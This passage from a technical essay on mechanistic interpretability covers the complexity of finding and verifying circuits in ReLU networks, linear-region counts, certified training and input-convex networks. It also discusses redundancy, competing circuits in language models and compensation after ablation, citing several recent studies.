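| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

Sampling took less than a third of a second per circuit, so the proofs took thousands of times more computation, but they added at most about three units to a circuit. Most circuits found by sampling failed somewhere in the region, so a circuit's match with the network on samples is weak evidence that it matches throughout the region.

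The results for patching robustness were similar. Between 38 and 58 percent of the circuits passed the stricter test with ablated units set to zero, and 33 to 63 percent passed with them set to averages. Proved circuits took between 3 and 90 minutes to find. On the digits they averaged 17 neurons, compared with 19 or 20 for the other circuits. A stricter test can lead a greedy search to a smaller circuit because the search doesn't find the smallest one under either test.

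Combining the two kinds of robustness can make the test monotonic, in which case one greedy pass finds a subset-minimal circuit. The theorem requires that the patching region include the input region and that any mixture of reachable activations also be reachable. The second condition is hard to meet, and the two-neuron example fails it: p reaches 1 only when x = 1, where q is 0.5, so p = 1 and q = 0 never occur together.

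Hadad and colleagues also have a method for finding the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of units whose removal breaks the network's behavior. If the test is monotonic, every sufficient circuit contains at least one unit from each blocking set. For the six-neuron network on (1, 1), the smallest blocking sets are {p, q} and {p, r}. The smallest set that shares a unit with both is {p}, so {p} is the smallest circuit.

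In larger networks, the algorithm tests small groups of units for blocking sets, then uses a solver to find the smallest set that shares a unit with each one found. The size of this set is a lower bound on the size of the minimum circuit, even if the algorithm has missed some blocking sets. In some runs that tested groups of up to three units, the greedy circuit was as large as the lower bound, which proves that it was a minimum. Finding a minimum circuit is NP-hard in general, so these trained networks were easier than the worst case. However, they were small vision models, and a network with 100 units already has about 167,000 groups of up to three.

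A small k makes it cheaper to check a circuit, but not necessarily to find one. On a single input every ReLU in the full network is decided, so k = 0, yet the local query is still NP-hard. We can combine k with the limits from the backward search, which starts at the output and tests only connected circuits. A circuit with s hidden units adds at most s undecided ReLUs to the network's k, so checking one candidate over a region takes about 2^(k+s) linear programs. With k = 10, four hidden units and ten incoming connections per unit, there are at most 46,060 candidates and 16,384 cases for each. At a thousand linear programs per second, this takes about nine days. (This bound is an inference from the earlier ones, not a published theorem.)

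### How many regions trained networks have

Real networks have far fewer linear regions than the maximum, which grows exponentially with depth and input dimension. In 2019, Boris Hanin and David Rolnick found that in typical untrained networks, the average number of regions along a straight line through input space grows only about linearly with the number of neurons. Researchers later found that the maximum is also misleading for trained networks.

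Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, counted every region in a square of inputs for networks with two inputs and three hidden layers of 32 neurons. Such a network could have up to about 1.5 × 10^8 regions. The researchers trained the networks to memorize random labels for different numbers of points:

| Training points | Regions before training | Regions after training |
|---|---|---|
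| 200 | 1,151 | 2,436 |
| 500 | 1,151 | 4,229 |
| 2,000 | 1,154 | 1,925 |
| 10,000 | 1,152 | 41 |

The network had failed to separate the 10,000 points, so the drop to 41 doesn't indicate an efficient solution. But even the largest count is only about 1/35,000 of the maximum.

Depth also adds fewer regions than the theory allows. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) estimates that increasing the depth from 2 to 4 in networks with 128 neurons per layer raised the number of regions from about 4,400 to 7,100. The theoretical bound rose from 6.6 × 10^7 to 4.4 × 10^15. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites earlier work in which the regions around a trained network's data tended to be relatively simple.

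One reason may be that training rarely finds weights that use the available regions efficiently. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers to fit piecewise linear functions of one variable. In principle, as few as five neurons could represent a function with 16 pieces, but training succeeded only with 144. For 24 or 32 pieces it never succeeded, even with 192 neurons. The constructions in the hardness proofs depend on getting many pieces from few neurons, so ordinary training may be unlikely to produce them.

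Enumerating the linear pieces is therefore easy for networks with two or three inputs, or along a line, such as all the brightness levels of one image. If the number of pieces grows linearly with the number of neurons, a network with a million ReLUs would have only around a million pieces to check.

But the number of regions grows quickly with the number of inputs. With three inputs, the same architecture had about 12,700 regions before training, 11 times as many as with two. If each further input also multiplied the count by 11, which is a crude guess, a network with 20 inputs would have about 6 × 10^21 regions. For images with hundreds of pixels, enumerating the regions is possible only within a small part of the input space where few ReLUs are undecided.

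### Random noise does not remove the hard cases

The hard networks in complexity proofs have carefully chosen weights, so small random changes to those weights might make the networks easy to analyze. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs is slow on specially constructed problems, but adding a little random noise to their numbers makes it fast on average. Training involves a lot of randomness, which might make trained networks easy for the same reason.

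*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that noise gives no such guarantee for ReLU networks. An adversary chooses a network with weights and biases between −1 and 1, and each weight and bias then receives independent random noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, or about 0.0005. No exact verifier can run in polynomial expected time for every network the adversary might choose, unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. This holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron has at most three inputs.

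The proof encodes a logical formula so that the network's largest output measures how many clauses can be true at once. For 6,000 clauses, the largest output is 2,000 if all of them can be true. In the other formulas the proof considers, at least a tenth of the clauses are false however the variables are set, so the largest output is at most 1,800. The verifier must decide whether the output can exceed 1,900, which leaves a margin of 100 either way. The noise shifts the output by at most about 52 on average, and the chance that it changes the answer is at most e^−750. The margin and the effect of the noise both grow in proportion to the number of clauses, so noise is no more likely to change the answer in larger networks.

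This rules out one general argument that typical networks must be easy to verify, but it doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify. The adversary chooses the network before the noise is added, and training has no reason to produce a network like this one. Each clause uses four ReLUs that are undecided over the region, so the example has k = 24,000. Soltanalian notes that the theorem doesn't rule out fast algorithms when few ReLUs are undecided, when the input dimension is fixed, or when training creates suitable margins. If trained networks are easier to verify, the reason has to be some structure like this rather than randomness alone.

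### Training for fewer undecided ReLUs

Training can reduce k directly by penalizing undecided ReLUs. If a neuron's incoming sum ranges from L to U, it is undecided when L is negative and U is positive. One possible penalty is −L × U whenever this product is positive. For a range from −0.2 to 3, the penalty is 0.6, and raising the bias by 0.2 removes it. The penalty has to apply to small regions around the data, because the network would be linear if every ReLU were decided over the whole input space.

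Certified training has a similar aim but penalizes possible errors instead of counting ReLUs. One common method passes a range of pixel values for each training image through the network and trains on the worst output that the resulting bounds allow. This favours weights that keep the ranges narrow, which makes them less likely to include zero.

Ladner and colleagues report results for networks trained this way. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that no allowed change to the pixels alters the answer. The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image.

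| Dataset and network | Allowed change per pixel | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider | 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, standard width | 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

Ordinary training on CIFAR-10 gives well over 90 percent accuracy, so certified training lowers accuracy substantially. The network trained for the larger change had fewer timeouts than the one trained for the smaller change, although its regions were four times as wide in every direction. Stronger certified training apparently made verification easier, but accuracy was 26 percentage points lower. Widening the network slightly improved accuracy but more than doubled the number of timeouts.

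### Input-convex networks

Another option is to restrict the weights so that some queries are easy whatever k is. For example, input-convex networks have no negative weights after the first layer, so they compute convex functions. A single linear program can find such a network's smallest output over a region. It treats each neuron's value as a variable that must be at least zero and at least the neuron's incoming sum. Since no later weight is negative, minimizing the output pushes these variables down to the ReLUs' true values, so there is no need to split.

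Finding the largest output is harder. A convex function on a box has its maximum at a corner, so with d inputs we can test all 2^d corners, about a million for 20 inputs. But a general polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist. Soltanalian describes an input-convex network that adds up |xᵢ − xⱼ| over the edges of a graph, using two ReLUs per edge. Its largest output is the largest number of edges that can run between two groups when we divide the graph's nodes, which is NP-hard to compute. We can therefore efficiently prove that an input-convex network's output never falls below a limit, but we may not be able to efficiently prove that it never exceeds one.

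Convexity also does not make the smallest circuit easy to find. The networks that encode the clique problem are input-convex because they have no negative weights, but the local query is still NP-hard for them.

Restricting a network to convex functions also reduces its accuracy on some tasks. For example, an input-convex network can't give a high output only for temperatures between 15 and 25 degrees, however long we train it.

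### Attention and smooth activations

The 2^k bound relies on the network becoming linear once every ReLU is fixed as on or off. A transformer stays nonlinear even then, because attention multiplies activations by one another and applies a softmax. Many language models also use smooth activations such as GELU, which have no on and off states to split on.

Verifiers can still divide the range of a smooth function into pieces and enclose each piece between straight lines, but this only approximates the function, and no fixed number of pieces makes it exact. The vision transformers in the competition show this difficulty, even though they had only two or three layers and their designers had replaced the usual normalization step with a simpler one. The winner settled 62 percent of the queries about them, compared with 89 percent for a photo classifier with about 50 times as many weights.

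The size of language models would be a problem even without attention. Llama 3.1 70B has about 2.3 million hidden MLP units for each word of text. If they were ReLUs and only 1 percent were undecided, k would be about 23,000 for a single word.

The competition's sentence classifiers avoid these problems by leaving the language model out of the verification. The language model turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the verifier checks a small ReLU network that takes the list as input. Each input region is a box around the numbers for several paraphrases of one sentence. The proof covers every point in the box, including many that correspond to no sentence.

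To extend the analysis deeper into the network, researchers could fix the attention patterns and normalization at their values for one prompt, as they do when building attribution graphs. A transformer with ReLUs would then be piecewise linear, and the 2^k bound would apply again. However, the proof would hold only for the frozen model, because the real model's attention patterns change as the input moves through the region.

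## Redundancy and competing circuits

A network is redundant when several circuits reproduce the same behaviour. Redundancy makes a search easier, because finding any one of these circuits is enough, but it also makes the result harder to interpret, because the circuit found is only one of several competing explanations. Adolfi and colleagues mention redundancy as an example of structure that could let general-purpose search methods work well on trained networks.

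### Two copies of one circuit

Suppose a network detects when inputs a and b are both 1, and training has produced two copies of the circuit that does this. In the first copy, neuron p₁ computes ReLU(a + b − 1) and neuron q₁ passes the value on. Neurons p₂ and q₂ do the same in the second copy. The output is on when q₁ + q₂ is at least 1. On the input (1, 1), each copy contributes 1.

| Query | Smallest answer |
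|---|---|
| Sufficient circuit on (1, 1) | {p₁, q₁} or {p₂, q₂} |
| Necessary circuit on (1, 1) | One neuron from each copy, such as {p₁, q₂} |
| Ablation on (1, 1) | One neuron from each copy |
| Clamping at 1 on (0, 0) | Any one neuron |
| Patching from (1, 1) into (0, 0) | Any one neuron |
| Patching from (0, 0) into (1, 1) | One neuron from each copy |
| Robustness on (1, 1) | The output survives the loss of any one neuron, but not of every pair |
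| Counting on (1, 1) | Seven sufficient circuits, two of them minimal |

Both copies also match the network on all four inputs, so the global query has the same two answers.

Removing any single neuron leaves the output on, so a method that scores each neuron by whether its removal changes the output would give all four a score of zero. A greedy search does better because it always ends with exactly one copy, but the order of removal determines which one.

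### Easier and harder queries

Redundancy can make it much easier to find a working circuit. Suppose a network has ten stages of 100 units, and each unit adds up the values from the stage before. Any circuit with one unit from each stage keeps the output on. There are 10^20 such circuits among about 2.6 × 10^23 sets of ten units, so a random set works about once in 2,600 tries. If only one set worked, a random search would need around 10^23 tries.

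The share of component sets that are sufficient circuits is therefore also a structural property. Counting sufficient circuits exactly is #P-hard, but testing random sets gives an estimate of their share when it is large.

The same redundancy makes the ablation query harder. Turning the output off requires removing a whole stage, so the smallest set of units that works has 100 members, far too many to find by testing every set.

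Adolfi and colleagues think that trained networks lack helpful structure, partly because different search methods return different circuits. Redundancy also weakens this argument, since methods would disagree in a redundant network even if each worked perfectly. The circuits themselves would have to be faulty for the disagreement to suggest that the search is hard.

### Counting every explanation of a small network

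In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Maxime Méloux and colleagues counted competing explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained MLPs on Boolean functions such as XOR and looked for explanations using two common strategies. The first is to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output without error, then interpret what its neurons compute. The second is to start with a candidate algorithm and look for places in the network that could implement it, where changing the activations must affect the output as the algorithm predicts.

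In one XOR network, the first strategy gave 85 perfectly accurate circuits. They had an average of about 536 valid interpretations each, for a total of 45,543. The second strategy gave 159 valid mappings between an algorithm and the network. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

One circuit can have many interpretations because activations have no labels. If a neuron is high only when both inputs are 1, it computes AND if "high" means true, and NAND if "high" means false. Finding 85 circuits also doesn't mean there are 85 different mechanisms, because a circuit can have perfect accuracy and still contain unnecessary parts. In the two-copy network, for example, seven circuits work but only two have no unnecessary parts.

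### Competing circuits in language models

Researchers can compare the circuits that different searches find, although nobody can list every circuit in a language model. They usually measure overlap as the number of edges two circuits share, divided by the number in either circuit.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for competing circuits. After finding a circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges, and GPT-2 chose the right name every time using either circuit alone, with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1 percent. Twenty circuits found with the penalty had only 11 edges shared by all of them. Twenty circuits found without the penalty, from different random starting points, had 20.

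The researchers extracted a circuit of three edges from the 11 shared ones, and it chose the right name 86.7 percent of the time. Removing any one of the three from the full model left its accuracy at 99.8 percent or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31 percent.

This tiny circuit may not work the way the full model does. It runs through an attention head that McDougall and colleagues had found to suppress whatever word the model is about to predict. The circuit gives the head the words themselves, but not the information it normally uses to decide where to attend, so it may attend to all of them about equally. After "Anna and Tom had lunch, and Tom handed the bill to", it would then suppress "Tom" twice and "Anna" once, which leaves "Anna" ahead. (This is an inference from the circuit's edges, not a finding of the paper.)

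The number of competing circuits also depends on what a circuit has to reproduce. With another search method, circuits trained only to get the task right overlapped by as little as 6 percent. When they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word, the lowest overlap was 34 percent. A stricter definition seems to rule out many competitors, but not all.

Chen and colleagues also prove that a task can have several circuits with little overlap, assuming mainly that the edges' contributions to the answer roughly add up. If they do, different sets of edges must often give nearly the same total. For example, 30 edges that each contribute between 0 and 1 form about a billion sets, with totals between 0 and 30. If differences below 0.01 don't matter, there are only about 3,000 distinguishable totals, so more than 350,000 sets must have nearly the same total.

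Circuits with different edges may still perform the same computation. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for copying circuits in the five Pythia models, varying how common the words were. Repeated searches within the same frequency range found circuits whose edges overlapped by 39 to 80 percent on average, depending on the model. But edges selected for only one range helped 81 to 97 percent as much on the other ranges as on their own. In the four larger models, the edges shared by most ranges recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance.

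Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asked whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same account of a model. Mahale searched GPT-2 small for indirect object identification circuits under thousands of combinations of published settings, 7,561 of which produced a usable circuit. The median overlap between circuits was 4 percent, and two circuits agreed on which prompts they got right barely more often than chance would predict. The most common description placed the behaviour in early layers (41 percent of the settings), and the next most common placed it in late layers (28 percent).

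However, a third of these circuits had only ten edges, and at some sizes the average accuracy was about 51 percent, no better than guessing between two names. Many of the circuits failed as explanations, so they do not count as competing explanations.

Unstable results could come from a small sample of prompts rather than from several valid circuits, as Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. When they resampled the prompts at random, circuits found in the same model overlapped by an average of 56 percent across three language models. Better estimates would not remove all of this variation, because even the exact effect of changing an edge in GPT-2 typically varied between prompts by about half its average size. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap under resampling is above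 80 percent.

### Compensation after an ablation

Removing an important part of a language model often does less damage than expected. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath et al., 2023) found that removing one attention layer increased the effect of another layer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found similar, though partial and noisy, compensation after removing single attention heads. One possible explanation is that the model contains backups that switch on when another part fails.

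Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that the parts that compensate for a removed part are counterweights, which were already opposing it before the removal. Suppose one part adds 4 to an output and a counterweight always subtracts half that amount, for a net contribution of 2. Removing the part also removes the counterweight's opposition, so the output falls by only 2. The part seems half as important as it is, although no other part has switched on to replace it.

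A partial ablation can distinguish a counterweight from a backup. Halving the part's signal halves a counterweight's opposition, whereas a backup might not respond until the signal falls below some threshold. Ahmad and colleagues ran this test on four models with 7 to 9 billion weights as the models judged statements true or false. One or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the effect on the answer. They varied the signal from these neurons and measured 81 later units. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly in proportion to the signal. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 passed the signal on.

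The researchers selected the 81 units for their links to words about truth and falsehood, so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the models. But in GPT-2's circuit for indirect object identification, seven of the ten heads they could test were also counterweights.

Compensation alone is weak evidence for competing circuits, because it can come from a counterweight rather than a second copy of the mechanism. Counterweights also make greedy search less reliable, because adding one to a sufficient circuit can make the circuit insufficient, which violates monotonicity.

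### Redundant representations

The same information can also be available in many places within a layer. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) reports an experiment on ResNet50, an image model. The researchers trained a simple classifier on a random 20 percent of the neurons in one late layer. Its accuracy on small colour photographs was within 5 percent of a classifier trained on the whole layer.

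Redundancy varies greatly between text embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for search or classification. Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025), in *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, found that two such models lost little classification performance when each list was cut to eight numbers, 0.2 percent of its length. Another model, E5-large, lost about 13 points when its lists were cut to 12.5 percent. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026) cites a finding by Takeshita and colleagues that removing up to half the numbers at random does little harm to search or classification.

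These experiments show that a new classifier can recover the information from many subsets of a layer's neurons. But the network's own later layers have fixed weights and may depend on neurons that a new classifier could do without. A redundant representation therefore doesn't imply that many sufficient circuits exist.

### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Some researchers think a mechanistic explanation should be unique, and safety work provides a good argument for this. Suppose a network has two copies of a circuit, each able to produce a dangerous behaviour, and an engineer finds and removes only one. The other copy still produces the behaviour, even though the circuit the engineer found matched the network's output on every input. To rule out the behaviour, the engineer needs to know about every circuit that can produce it.

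Others argue that an explanation only has to support the predictions or interventions that people want to make. The two-copy network has no single true circuit, because both copies run every time. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, argue that comparing mechanisms at all requires accepting some non-uniqueness. An explanation describes a network at a chosen level of detail. They prove that if two models count as having the same mechanism whenever they match at some level of detail, then any two models with the same outputs have the same mechanism, so the comparison would reveal nothing about their internal workings.

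The two positions differ less if an explanation has to predict the result of every intervention. A description of the first copy alone wrongly predicts that removing p₁ will turn off the network's output. Only a description that includes both copies correctly predicts the result of every removal.

Comparing inputs and outputs can't reveal this difference, because the copies' outputs always match. *How far can observation take us*, an essay on competing circuits, reports that such comparisons are not enough even far outside the training data. Its sequel, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports more progress with counterfactual tests, which check what would have happened with different activations. These tests still left doubt about which edges belonged to the circuit.

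Networks may also share an algorithm even when their circuits contain different units. *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition* reports that networks trained on this task converge on the same algorithm across architectures, random seeds and training settings. There could then be only one explanation at the level of the algorithm, even if the choice of units is partly arbitrary.

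How much a circuit's uniqueness matters depends on the claim. Finding one circuit is enough to guide an edit if tests on the full model show that the edit works, but it does not establish that nothing else in the model can produce the behaviour.

### How training affects redundancy

Excess width has the clearest measured effect on redundancy. In the small Boolean networks of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 as the networks became wider. The number fell when a network had to learn more functions at once. A 2026 follow-up, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found significantly more equivalent circuits in small networks with larger hidden layers. Task complexity was another strong predictor. On simpler tasks, networks collapsed to one causal pathway with increasingly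 redundant circuits.

In principle, an L1 penalty on the weights' absolute values should discourage duplicates. A neuron with one input weight and one output weight, both equal to 1, has a penalty of 2. Two neurons with weights of about 0.71 together compute the same output, but their total penalty is 2.83. Ordinary weight decay penalizes squared weights, so the penalty is 2 in both cases. In the follow-up's experiments, however, L1 penalties correlated only weakly with uniqueness, as did orthogonalization, which pushes sets of weights to point in different directions.

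Dropout switches off random units during training, so it should favour networks that keep working without any particular unit. Pruning should make networks depend more on each remaining unit. If we remove units until removing any further group would change the output, the whole remaining network is its only sufficient circuit. Few researchers, if any, have measured how dropout or pruning changes the number of circuits. In image models, the training objective and dataset largely determined the amount of diffuse redundancy.

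Training with mostly zero weights may also reduce redundancy. Gao and colleagues found circuits in their weight-sparse transformers, and removing those circuits severely damaged performance. This would not have happened if the models had contained complete second copies of those circuits.
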